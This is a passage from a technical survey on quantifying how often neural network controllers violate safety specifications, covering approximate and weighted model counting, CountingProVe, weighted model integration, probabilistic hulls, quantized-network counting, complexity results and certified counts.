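These results also provide a rough check on NPAQ's accuracy. For each network and attribute, NPAQ estimated separately how often the prediction stayed the same, rose, or fell. The three shares should add up to 100%, and the 12 sums lie between 98.4% and 103.1%. The true errors therefore seem to be a few percent, far below the guaranteed bound. Tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 on three of the fairness formulas changed the estimates by at most about 10% but increased the running time 16-fold on average.

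Random testing would also have been enough for the fairness study. Apart from one share reported as 0.00%, every share is at least 2%, so about 900 random inputs would have given the same guarantee for each of the others. NPAQ's experiments show that approximate counting works on binarized networks of this size, but they provide little evidence about the rare violations for which a controller's designer would need approximate counting.

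Another of their experiments shows the problem with counting all inputs equally. They trained networks to give a chosen answer whenever an image contained a secret trigger pattern. One of these networks gave that answer for 77.7% of test images with the trigger, but for only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Almost all of the 2⁹⁶ possible images look like random noise, so the count mostly reflects how the network handles noise. The same can happen with a controller if most combinations of its input bits never occur in use.

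### Weights and the tilt problem

*Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2014) adapted the hashing method to weighted counts. Its counter, WeightMC, also adds XOR constraints, but it stops when the remaining solutions have a small total weight. It multiplies that weight by a power of two to estimate the full count and takes the median of these estimates over many rounds, with the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee.

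One violation may weigh as much as millions of others combined, so the estimate varies greatly between rounds depending on whether the random half of the violations contains it. WeightMC therefore requires an upper bound r on the tilt, the ratio of the largest model weight to the smallest.

For ε = 0.8, WeightMC stops listing violations when their total weight exceeds 46 times its current upper bound on the largest single weight. If the other violations are much lighter than the heaviest, it may have to list up to 46r of them, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to r. With r = 3, WeightMC handled formulas with nearly 64,000 variables. Its overall relative error was about 3.6% where exact counts were available.

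The assumption of a small tilt is less convincing for controllers than for many other problems. Chakraborty and colleagues consider it reasonable for many problems because two situations that fit the same evidence rarely differ enormously in probability. But if each detector in a controller confirms an intruder with probability 0.9, each multiplies the possible tilt by 9. Controller B's two violations differ only in x2, so their tilt is 9. With 20 free detector bits, the tilt could reach 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. Dudek and colleagues calculated a tilt bound of at least 2⁶⁶ for the network formulas from NPAQ and ruled out WeightMC for this reason.

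Chakraborty and colleagues also proposed a version for large tilts. It divides the models into bands in which weights differ by at most a factor of two, counts each band separately and adds the results. A tilt of 2⁶⁶ would require only 67 bands. But selecting a band adds a constraint on a sum of the logarithms of the weights, and no solver at the time could efficiently combine such constraints with XORs.

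### Turning weights into extra models

Dudek and colleagues avoid the tilt problem by converting a weighted count into an unweighted one. Their tool, DeWeight, adds helper variables so that a more probable input has more models, then passes the larger formula to ApproxMC.

Suppose an input x is 1 with probability 2/3. DeWeight adds a helper variable a and the clause x ∨ a. If x = 1, then a can take either value, which gives two models. If x = 0, then a must be 1, which gives one model. Two of the three models therefore have x = 1, which matches the probability of 2/3.

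For a general probability p/q, the formula needs p combinations of helper values when x = 1 and q − p when x = 0. A detector that confirms with probability 9/10 takes four helpers:

x ⇒ (a1 ∨ (a2 ∧ a3 ∧ a4))

¬x ⇒ (a1 ∧ a2 ∧ a3 ∧ a4)

The first line allows nine combinations, eight with a1 = 1 and one with a1 = 0, and the second line allows one. The number of helpers for each input is the larger of log₂ p and log₂(q − p), rounded up. The weighted count is the number of models of the extended formula divided by the product of the denominators q.

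For the alert controller, the denominators are 10, 10 and 100; the last is 100 because an intruder is in range with probability 1/100. Controller A's violation (0,0,1) has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 model in the extended formula, and dividing by 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 gives a weight of 0.0001, as before. Controller B has one model for (0,0,1) and nine for (0,1,1), so its violations weigh 10/10,000 = 0.001. The conversion is exact and the divisor is known, so ApproxMC's guarantee applies unchanged to the weighted count.

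An earlier conversion could handle only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so users had to round all others. Rounding 2/3 to 3/4 also changes 1/3 to 1/4, which introduces an error factor of 4/3 for each input that is 0. Over 66 inputs, the error can reach (4/3)⁶⁶, or about 1.76 × 10⁸, which makes the guarantee useless.

Dudek and colleagues compared the two methods on the NPAQ formulas, after removing 126 that have no models. Each run had an eight-hour limit.

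| Weights of the input bits | Formulas | DeWeight solved | Earlier conversion solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 for every bit | 930 | 622 | 489 |
| random, with one decimal place | 930 | 394 | 108 |

DeWeight was the only tool tested that returned useful guarantees, but it solved only 42% of the formulas once the weights had one decimal place. NPAQ had solved nearly all of the formulas without weights, though with a 24-hour time limit.

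The helpers add work for the counter, which has to include them in its XOR constraints, so 100 inputs with probability 9/10 become 500 variables. When a fraction requires too many helpers, Dudek and colleagues give a method for finding the closest one that requires fewer. With three helpers, for instance, it replaces 4/25 with 1/6, whereas the earlier conversion would use 1/8. They report that DeWeight works well for up to about 100 projected variables and weights with up to about three decimal places. Rare sensor faults require many helpers. A fault probability of one in a million, for example, requires 20 for a single input bit.

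## Counting violations in real-valued and quantized networks

NPAQ and the other counters in the last two sections need a Boolean formula. Binarizing a real-valued controller to get that formula changes the controller's violations. Marzari and colleagues instead count violations on the original network, a task they call #DNN-Verification.

They use a grid of inputs to keep the count finite. They argue that this is no limitation in practice because computers store numbers with a finite number of digits. However, their experiments mostly use steps of 0.001, which is much coarser than the precision a controller computes with.

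They also prove that the task is #P-complete, by turning Boolean formulas into ReLU networks in a way that preserves the count. For a clause whose three literals q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up these values gives the number of true clauses. If the specification forbids this sum from reaching the total number of clauses, the violations are exactly the formula's models. A fast exact counter for ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast model counter.

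### Halving boxes

The exact method starts with the box of all inputs that meet the precondition and uses an ordinary verifier:

1. Ask whether the box contains a violation. If not, its count is zero.
2. Ask whether the box contains a safe input. If not, every grid point in it is a violation.
3. If it contains both, halve the box, repeat the procedure for each half and add the two counts.

Step 2 is the usual query with the postcondition negated, so any sound and complete verifier can answer both questions. With an incomplete verifier, the count may be too high.

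The small controller used earlier to illustrate branch and bound can show how this works. Changing its constant from 0.3 to −0.5 gives

y = x1 − max(0, x1 − x2) − 0.5

and the specification still requires y > 0. Here y is the smaller of the two inputs minus 0.5, so an input is a violation if x1 or x2 is at most 0.5.

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Contains a violation? | Contains a safe input? | Outcome |
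|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | halve x1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | yes | no | all violations |
| above 0.5 | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | halve x2 |
| above 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | yes | no | all violations |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | no | not asked | all safe |

After nine calls to the verifier, the method finds that violations fill 75% of the square. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the safe box contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 10,201 points. The other 7,701 are violations, a rate of 75.5%. The same procedure gave a count of 8,951 violations among 10,201 points in Marzari and colleagues' toy network.

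In this example, the cuts fall exactly on the boundary between safe inputs and violations. Usually the boundary is slanted, and the boxes along it have to shrink to single grid points. With n inputs and k steps per input, a slanted boundary crosses roughly kⁿ⁻¹ grid cells. For k = 1,000, that is about 1,000 cells with two inputs and 10¹² with five. A faster verifier shortens each call but doesn't reduce the number of boxes.

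### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues' approximate method, CountingProVe, follows one random path through the tree of boxes instead of exploring all of it. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample violations in the current box and find the median of their values for one input.
2. Cut the box at the median and toss a coin to decide which part to keep.
3. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly.
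4. Multiply this count by 2ˢ⁻ᵝ, where β is a small positive safety margin.

After t rounds, the smallest result is the lower bound on the number of violations.

Let N be the true number of violations and C the number in a round's final box. Every violation lies on exactly one side of each cut, and the coin keeps that side with probability 1/2. A violation therefore survives s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ, wherever the cuts are. The expected value of C is N/2ˢ, so the expected value of the round's estimate is

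2ˢ⁻ᵝ × N/2ˢ = 2⁻ᵝ × N

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity reaches k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. The estimate exceeds N only if it is more than 2ᵝ times its expected value, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵝ. The smallest of t independent estimates exceeds N only if all of them do, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵝᵗ.

The experiments use β = 0.02 and t = 350. By this argument, the probability that one round is too high is at most 98.6%, but the probability that all 350 are too high is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

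For example, suppose there are 1,000 violations and each round makes three cuts. A round that ends with 130 violations gives an estimate of 130 × 2²·⁹⁸ ≈ 1,026, which is too high. Another round that ends with 120 gives 947, so the lower bound is at most 947.

CountingProVe gets an upper bound by running the same procedure on safe inputs. If at least 96% of inputs are safe, the violation rate is at most 4%.

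Marzari and colleagues claim that the interval is correct with the same probability as each bound, 1 − 2⁻ᵝᵗ. Their proof doesn't support this, because the interval is wrong if either bound is wrong. The two error probabilities can add up to 2 × 2⁻⁷, or about 1.6%, so the guaranteed confidence is 98.4% rather than the stated 99%. Running 383 rounds per bound would guarantee 99%.

### Why a polynomial-time method is possible

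CountingProVe can run in polynomial time even though the task is #P-complete. Each cut removes part of the box, so after roughly as many cuts as the input has bits, only a few grid points remain, and counting them is quick. If the number of samples and the time limits are also polynomial, the total running time is too.

CountingProVe's guarantee doesn't limit the width of the interval, since zero is always a correct lower bound on the violation rate and 100% is always a correct upper bound. If the cuts divide the violations unevenly, many rounds end in a box with no violations, and CountingProVe returns a lower bound of zero. ApproxMC guarantees an estimate within a chosen factor of the true count, but it needs a SAT solver to do so.

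### Violation rates on small networks and ACAS Xu

The test networks with two, five and ten inputs each had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. The experiments also covered the larger ACAS Xu networks, where property φ2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder.

| Network | Exact rate | Exact time | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, first | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
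| 2 inputs, second | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 inputs, third | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
| 5 inputs, first | none | over 24 h | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| 5 inputs, second | none | over 24 h | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 min |
| 10 inputs | none | over 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7, φ2 | none | over 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The intervals contain the exact rate in all three cases where the exact method finished. The exact method used a verifier from 2018, so current tools would probably do better. A network with only two inputs needs neither method, because a grid with steps of 0.001 has about a million points, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them within seconds.

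The safety margin β largely determines how tight the bounds can be, because the expected lower bound is at most 2⁻ᵝ times the true rate. The second two-input network has a true rate of 55.22%, so β = 1.5 limits the expected lower bound to 55.22% × 2⁻¹·⁵ = 19.5%. With β = 1.5 and five rounds, CountingProVe returned an interval of 19.39% to 84.35% after 32 seconds. With β = 0.1 and 70 rounds, it returned 51.36% to 59.17% after eight minutes.

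Even if a network has no violations, CountingProVe's expected upper bound is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵝ, which is 1.4% for β = 0.02. Property φ3 holds for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, yet the reported upper bounds for five of them are between 2.26% and 2.88%. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take nearly five million rounds per bound even if every cut were perfect, or about six years at the measured speed.

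For network 3.3 and property φ2, checking whether any violation exists is far more useful than counting violations. Marzari and colleagues list the network among those that violate φ2 and give an interval of 0% to 2.54% for its violation rate, which took 245 minutes to compute. But in the same paper, they also report that α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that the network never violates φ2.

The intervals are also too wide to rank the networks, although choosing the safest network is one of the proposed uses. On φ2, any two of the intervals for networks 2.1 to 5.1 overlap, because the highest lower bound is 2.35% and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%.

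Random testing would bound the violation rate more tightly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 random inputs give a 99% confidence interval as narrow as CountingProVe's average on φ2, 2.83 percentage points. A computer can run an ACAS Xu network that many times in about a second. CountingProVe uses up to three million sample points per cut on these networks, and that many random inputs would estimate the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence level. The experiments therefore give no reason to prefer CountingProVe to sampling for estimating a rate.

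Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, covers ways to scale these counters with better bounds and parallel computing, as well as methods that list safe regions with probabilistic guarantees. Unlike a violation rate estimated by sampling, such a list can show where the unsafe inputs are.

### Replacing the sum with an integral

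A violation rate weights all grid points equally. Weighted model counting allows unequal weights for Boolean inputs, and weighted model integration allows them for real-valued inputs. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) applies the latter to neural networks and other trained models.

The method takes a formula F, which may contain both Boolean variables and linear inequalities, and a density w, which describes how likely each input is. Each consistent choice of truth values for the variables and inequalities defines a region in which the network is linear. The weighted model integral adds up the probabilities of all regions in which F is true:

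WMI(F, w) = Σ (over regions R of F) ∫ (over R) w(x) dx

If all variables are Boolean, the integrals disappear and the formula becomes the weighted model count.

For the controller with constant −0.5, the violations form two regions, one for each case of its ReLU neuron:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then y = x2 − 0.5, and the violations have x2 ≤ 0.5.
- If x1 < x2, then y = x1 − 0.5, and the violations have x1 ≤ 0.5.

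If all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, w is 1 everywhere. Each region then has an area of 3/8, and the total is 75%, the same as the result from halving boxes, but computed without a grid.

Now suppose that large values of x1 are more common, with density w = 2x1. To integrate over the first region, x1 runs from x2 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.5:

∫ (1 − x2²) dx2 = 1/2 − 1/24 = 11/24

For the second region, x2 runs from x1 to 1 and x1 from 0 to 0.5:

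∫ 2x1(1 − x1) dx1 = 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6

The failure probability is 11/24 + 1/6 = 5/8, or 62.5%. If the precondition covers only some of the inputs, dividing by its integral gives the failure probability among those inputs.

The density can be any piecewise polynomial, so it can describe inputs that depend on each other, such as sensors that tend to fail together. It can also come from a model trained on recorded data. As with weighted model counting, the result is only as accurate as the density.

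Weighted model integration can also check requirements that compare two inputs, by including two copies of the network in the formula. Morettin and colleagues trained a small network to predict from three features whether a person's income exceeds $35,000. Raising any feature should never lower the prediction. The network was about 90% accurate, but the calculation showed that it broke this rule for one of the features in 20% of the input space. Test accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because it is measured on one input at a time.

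### What weighted model integration costs

Morettin and colleagues identify two sources of difficulty. One is the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Listing them is at least as hard as model counting. The other is computing the integral over each region, which is at least as hard as computing its volume and requires a lot of computation as the number of inputs grows.

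They measured the running time on a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether the probability of the prediction changing was below 10% when every input could move by at most ε. Before integrating, they computed bounds on the neurons and removed the case splits that could not occur for inputs within this range. For ε = 0.1, this reduced the average time per point from 276 to 71 seconds.

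Larger boxes took much longer. At ε = 0.2, the network's prediction never changed within the boxes around 72 of the 100 points, and these took about 100 seconds each on average. The 12 points where the prediction changed with a probability above 10% took an average of 5,067 seconds, or 84 minutes. Dividing the problem into up to 16 parts and stopping once the total probability passed 10% reduced this average to 46 minutes.

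These boxes cover only a small part of the input space. An ACAS Xu network has two more inputs and three times as many neurons, and specifications such as φ2 cover a much larger region. Exact integration at that scale would require a substantial advance.

### Certain bounds from safe and violating boxes

A box is much easier to integrate over than an arbitrary region. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a box is the product of each input's probability of falling within its interval. If the inputs are correlated, a change of coordinates makes them independent, and boxes in the new coordinates are tilted in the original ones.

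Suppose a verifier has proved that boxes with a total probability of 95% are safe and that boxes with a total of 1% contain only violations. The failure probability is then between 1% and 5%, depending on the undecided 4%. These bounds are certain for the given distribution, unlike those from ApproxMC or CountingProVe, which can be wrong because they depend on random choices.

The width of the interval depends on how efficiently the method can divide the undecided boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to choose where to cut:

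1. Pick the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Run the network on random points in the box. If some are safe and others are violations, keep mainly those whose outputs lie close to the limit in the specification.
3. Fit a regression tree to these points. Each branch of the tree splits on one input, so its leaves divide the box into smaller boxes.
4. Use the verifier CROWN to label each new box safe, violating or undecided.

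The samples affect only where the cuts go, so an unlucky sample can make the bounds looser but never wrong. The paper calls the decided boxes probabilistic hulls.

They tested the method on ACAS Xu with property φ2 and normally distributed inputs, and compared it with ProbStar, an earlier tool that follows sets of inputs through the network. The table gives failure probabilities, converted from their safety probabilities.

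| Network | Hull method | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0% to 1.53% | 47 s | 0.28% to 6.63% | 316 s |
| 2-9 | 0.006% to 4.60% | 249 s | 0.03% to 12.04% | 747 s |
| 3-1 | 2.79% to 7.67% | 190 s | 3.05% to 8.61% | 274 s |
| 3-7 | 0.01% to 7.64% | 386 s | 0.23% to 8.84% | 465 s |
| 5-3 | 0% to 2.66% | 81 s | 0% to 4.60% | 145 s |

The hull method produced a narrower interval than ProbStar, in less time, on all nine networks tested. Plain branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, exceeded its two-hour limit on every network. The time comparison is somewhat uneven because the hull method ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar could not use. The times also exclude a search over 250 parameter settings, run on network 1-6.

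ProbStar found at least as much failure probability as the hull method on each network, while the hull method proved more of the input space safe. If both tools are sound, an engineer can combine their results to bound the failure probability, which for network 3-1 lies between 3.05% and 7.67%.

Much of the remaining width comes from the stopping rule. In principle, the method can continue until the total undecided probability is below any chosen limit, but in these experiments it stopped once no single undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵. On network 3-7, the undecided boxes still added up to 7.6%, so there were at least 7,600 of them.

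More inputs make the problem much harder. On a rocket landing controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLU neurons, the hull method took 13 to 34 seconds, but its intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. A 65-point interval is almost useless to someone who has to approve a controller. ProbStar took about two to four minutes, and its intervals were 36 to 83 points wide.

Unlike ProbStar, the hull method also works with activation functions other than ReLU. On versions of the ACAS Xu networks that use the smooth tanh function, Li, Chen and colleagues obtained intervals 1.4 to 7.8 points wide in 1 to 22 minutes.

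### Counting in fixed-point arithmetic

Devices with little memory or power often run quantized networks, which store each number in a small, fixed number of bits. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues test networks in which every number has eight bits, four of them after the binary point. An input between −1 and 1 can take only 33 values, in steps of 1/16. A count over this grid is exact because the network has no other inputs.

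The tool VerQ2 treats the network as a program and follows all its possible paths, a technique called symbolic execution. At each hidden neuron, the path splits into three cases: the output is zero, it reaches the largest number that eight bits can store, or it lies in between. VerQ2 records integer inequalities that describe which inputs follow each path. It uses the SMT solver Z3 to discard paths that no input can follow, then counts the misclassified inputs at the end of each remaining path.

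The inequalities also describe rounding. The number 2.75 is stored as 2.75 × 16 = 44, and a weight of 0.3125 as 5. Their product is 220, which has eight bits after the binary point instead of four. The network rounds it to the integer n that satisfies

16n − 8 ≤ 220 < 16n + 8

so n = 14, which represents 0.875 instead of the exact product, 0.859375. A verifier that treats the arithmetic as exact could place such an input on the wrong side of a decision.

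Downing and colleagues compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a person's voice. For one patient, they let two of the measurements take any value, which gives a region of 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. The first network misclassified 12 of these and the second 273. But the count for one region can be a poor guide to the whole network. Over 11 such regions, the second network misclassified an average of 4.6% of inputs, compared with 9.6% for the first.

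A larger experiment used 16 networks, with ten regions per network and a limit of 30 minutes for each. In each region, 11 of the measurements varied by up to 0.2, which gave around three billion inputs.

| Result | Regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no misclassified inputs | 114 | 56 s |
| Exact, some misclassified inputs | 5 | 74 s |
| Minimum number of misclassified inputs | 41 | 1,088 s |

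Most of the exact counts are zero, which an existence check would also have shown, but the other five are more informative. In one region, exactly 374 of 2.95 billion inputs are misclassified, so a tester would need to try about eight million random inputs to expect one misclassification.

VerQ2 is less effective when misclassified inputs are common, because Z3 finds them one at a time. In the 41 incomplete cases, VerQ2 could only report how many it had found. The sampling tool Provero's estimates of the misclassified share in these cases were tighter by an average of 5.6 percentage points, but its guarantee is probabilistic. An engineer could therefore sample first and use VerQ2 only if sampling finds no violations.

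Downing and colleagues estimate that checking every input in a region would take 22 to 25 hours. This assumes about 40,000 inputs per second, which is slow for networks of this size. At a million per second, three billion inputs would take 50 minutes, still much longer than VerQ2 needed for its exact results. Each further measurement multiplies the number of inputs, so checking them all soon becomes impossible.

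### Counting through a C program

Building a formula directly from a network requires separate rules for each kind of layer and number format. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) avoids this by using CBMC, an existing verifier for C programs. It writes the trained model as a C program and adds the specification. CBMC then translates the program into CNF, and a model counter computes the projected count over the inputs. The same method works for any trained model that can be written in C, such as a decision tree.

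The resulting formulas were too hard for the counters of the time if a network had more than 16 input features. In the main experiment, the 16 inputs were yes-or-no entries describing a four-node graph. There are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such graphs, so running the network on all of them would have been faster than model counting.

The results still show that a test set can be very misleading. One network had to recognize graphs that represent a strict order, such as "smaller than". Of the graphs it accepted, 92% were correct on the test set, but only 5.35% were correct among all 65,536 graphs. Its overall accuracy on all graphs was still 94.1%. Very few graphs represent a strict order, so the network wrongly accepted far more graphs than it correctly accepted.

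Counting is easier for decision trees. For a tree that classifies handwritten digits, Usman and colleagues counted over regions of up to 10²⁷² images, made by changing each pixel of an image by at most one brightness level. Around one image of a zero, the count showed that the tree classified 66.67% of the region correctly, and a sample of 10,000 images gave 67.05%. Around an image of a four, the count gave 99.99% but the sample gave 63.58%. If the samples were drawn evenly from the same region, chance cannot explain such a large gap, so at least one of these two results must be wrong. Testing a few thousand random inputs takes little compute and can catch such errors before anyone relies on a count.

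## Cost and exactness compared

Counting a network's violations usually takes much longer than checking whether it has any. Complexity theory partly explains the gap, but its results concern the hardest networks, not typical ones. The two methods also produce different kinds of errors, which matter as much as running time to anyone who has to approve a controller.

### Worst-case difficulty

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues claimed in their 2017 Reluplex paper that the existence question for ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

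One way to show that the question belongs to NP is to guess a violation and run the network on it. This requires a limit on how many digits the violation's real numbers need, and the original proof set none. Sälzer and Lange instead guess, for each ReLU neuron, which of its two cases applies. This takes one bit per neuron and leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If all the weights are rational, a solvable linear program has a solution with only polynomially many digits, so if any violation exists, one of that length exists too.

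The hardness proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. It also needs a correction, because real-valued inputs can produce the required output without matching any model of the formula. With that correction, the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive.

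Limiting the number of ReLU neurons makes the problem easy in theory. With 20, a verifier can solve all 2²⁰ (about a million) linear programs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the number of ReLU neurons as the source of the difficulty and calls a polynomial-time method unlikely for any practically useful class of networks.

For counting, Baluta and colleagues show how to turn any CNF formula into a binarized network with exactly as many violations as the formula has models. Counting violations of binarized networks is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. It is also in #P, because running the network quickly checks whether an input is a violation, so it is #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues proved the same for ReLU networks on a grid of inputs. Their proof builds on the one by Katz and colleagues, but the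 gap in the hardness argument does not affect their result, because a grid can restrict each input to exactly 0 or 1.

Counting can be hard even when the existence question is trivial. Suppose a controller needs at least one pair of compatible sensors in which both work, and let xi = 1 mean that sensor i has failed. The controller fails when every pair contains a failed sensor. If the pairs are (1,2), (2,3) and (3,4), the violation formula is

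(x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x3 ∨ x4)

A formula like this, with two variables per clause and no negations, is in monotone 2-CNF. Setting every variable to 1 always satisfies it, so checking whether a model exists is trivial. This formula has 8 models among its 16 assignments, but counting the models of an arbitrary monotone 2-CNF formula is #P-complete.

Estimating a model count to within a guaranteed factor is at least as hard as deciding whether any solution exists, because the estimate has to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. Baluta and colleagues point out that a polynomial-time randomized algorithm for computing such estimates for all binarized networks would imply NP = RP. Randomized algorithms could then solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which few researchers expect.

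An estimate isn't much harder to get than a verdict, since it takes only polynomially many SAT calls. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of calls for ApproxMC as proportional to (1/ε²) × log n × log(1/δ), where n is the number of input bits. Going from 100 to 200 bits adds only about one step to the search in each round.

Exact counting appears to be far harder. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a program with access to an exact counter could answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. The hierarchy includes questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as whether there is an alert threshold for which a controller meets its specification on every input. A polynomial-time SAT solver would make approximate counting fast, but nobody knows whether it would do the same for exact counting.

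### What worst-case results predict

Unless P = NP, no verifier or exact counter will be fast on every network. Better tools can only make the difficult networks rarer or confine them to larger sizes.

These results don't predict how long a tool will take on a particular controller. Current verifiers settle most ACAS Xu queries in seconds, even though the networks allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. An algorithm that makes only polynomially many SAT calls can still make thousands of them, each taking minutes.

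The results do not imply that counting is harder on every network. A controller with 20 input bits has about a million possible inputs, and running it on all of them gives the verdict, the exact count and the weighted count for any choice of weights. On a controller without violations, ApproxMC does the same work as a SAT solver, because it stops when its first search finds no violations.

### Verdicts and counts on the same queries

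The 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It used 960 robustness queries about binarized networks from Baluta and colleagues' benchmark. No violation exists for 125 of these queries. The table compares Yang and colleagues' tools, which handle neurons' cardinality constraints directly, with tools that first translate the constraints into clauses.

| Task | Queries | Time limit | Answered | Certified |
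|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that no violation exists, direct | 125 | 500 s | 125 | 124 |
| Prove that no violation exists, clauses | 125 | 500 s | 77 | 77 |
| Estimate the count, direct | 960 | 5,000 s | 832 | 827 |
| Estimate the count, clauses | 960 | 5,000 s | 663 | 41 |

The counters used ApproxMC's usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

The resulting 99% and 86% are not directly comparable, because the counting tools had ten times as long and ran on a different set of queries. In the other 835 queries a violation exists and serves as the certificate. With these included, the solver could certify 959 of its 960 verdicts, compared with 827 certified estimates from the counting tools.

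Yang and colleagues also ran tools without certificates on all 960 queries. Their solver reached a verdict on every query within 75 seconds, and took about one second on average. The approximate counter finished 868 queries, and the exact counter Ganak finished 424. The average scores count each unfinished query as twice the time limit. Without these penalties, the approximate counter averaged about 190 seconds per finished query, and Ganak about 1,500 seconds. These averages understate how much slower the counters are than the solver, because they leave out the queries the counters did not finish.

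Model counting takes longer than SAT solving, but it provides information that the SAT verdict lacks. The verdict is "satisfiable" for all 835 queries with a violation, so it can't be used to rank one network above another. Counting produced certified estimates for 827 queries. Even if these include all 125 violation-free queries, at least 702 of the 835 queries with a violation (84%) received an estimate.

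However, these queries are about small image classifiers, not controllers. The robustness sets in Baluta and colleagues' study are also small enough to check image by image, so although the experiment compares the solver with the counter fairly, it doesn't show that either needs the least computation to count violations in sets of this size.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate for "unsatisfiable" is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction. Each clause has to follow from the formula and the clauses before it. For controller A, one of them could be

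¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ v1

To check this clause, the checker assumes it is false, which means x1 = 1, x3 = 1 and v1 = 0. The first neuron fires when at least two of its inputs are true, so v1 must be 1. This contradicts the assumption, so the checker accepts the clause. It never has to guess or search, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver.

Yang and colleagues also used proof software to prove their checker correct, down to its machine code. An engineer who uses it doesn't have to trust the solver. But the certificate starts from the formula, so checking it can't reveal a mistake in translating the network or the specification into that formula.

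Certifying an estimate is harder because the counter makes random choices. Tan and colleagues proved ApproxMC's (ε, δ) guarantee once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and each run then produces a certificate that the counter followed the algorithm.

Suppose one round of counting ends with m XOR constraints. To confirm this, a checker needs three things:

- at least 73 violations that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, which shows that the counter did not stop too late
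- all violations that satisfy all m constraints, of which there are at most 72
- a proof that the second list is complete

The checker can confirm the listed violations by substitution, so only the last item requires an unsatisfiability proof. A run with 67 rounds needs about 67 such proofs, even though the counter may make up to 34,000 SAT calls.

Tan and colleagues describe the result as correct "modulo randomness". A trusted program supplies random bits to both the counter and the checker. The certificate proves that the reported estimate follows from these bits, but not that the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. With δ = 0.2, up to 20% of the possible bit strings may lead to an estimate outside that range.

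A developer who draws the random bits could run the counter ten times and submit only the lowest estimate. Its certificate would pass, but the probability that the estimate is too low could be as high as 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An approving authority should therefore draw the bits itself, after the developer has fixed the controller, and choose a much smaller δ.

The clause-based tools certified only 41 estimates because a certificate has to record the value of every variable for each listed violation, and the clause encoding adds so many helper variables that the files become enormous. Without helper variables, the certificate only has to record the values of the inputs and neurons.

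Certificates have exposed errors that ordinary testing missed. Yang and colleagues' solver stores "fewer than k literals are true" by negating the literals and requiring enough of the negations to be true. But it did not negate them in the list it uses to track changes. When a literal l became true, the solver could add one to its count of true literals, even though ¬l had just become false. Such an error can make a solver discard inputs that contain a violation.

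Tan and colleagues found several problems in ApproxMC and the SAT solver it calls. The solver had a bug in its handling of XOR constraints that its standard tests with random formulas could not detect. ApproxMC drew slightly biased random bits and could run forever on certain random seeds. The written proof of its guarantee also had minor flaws. Nobody had reported any of these problems, although ApproxMC had been in use for years.

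Certification is less advanced for real-valued networks than for Boolean formulas. According to Yang and colleagues, no fully verified proof checker existed for the usual neural network verifiers in 2025. Exact counters for Boolean formulas have proof formats, including MICE and CPOG, and tools that check the proofs.

### Real arithmetic and the code that runs

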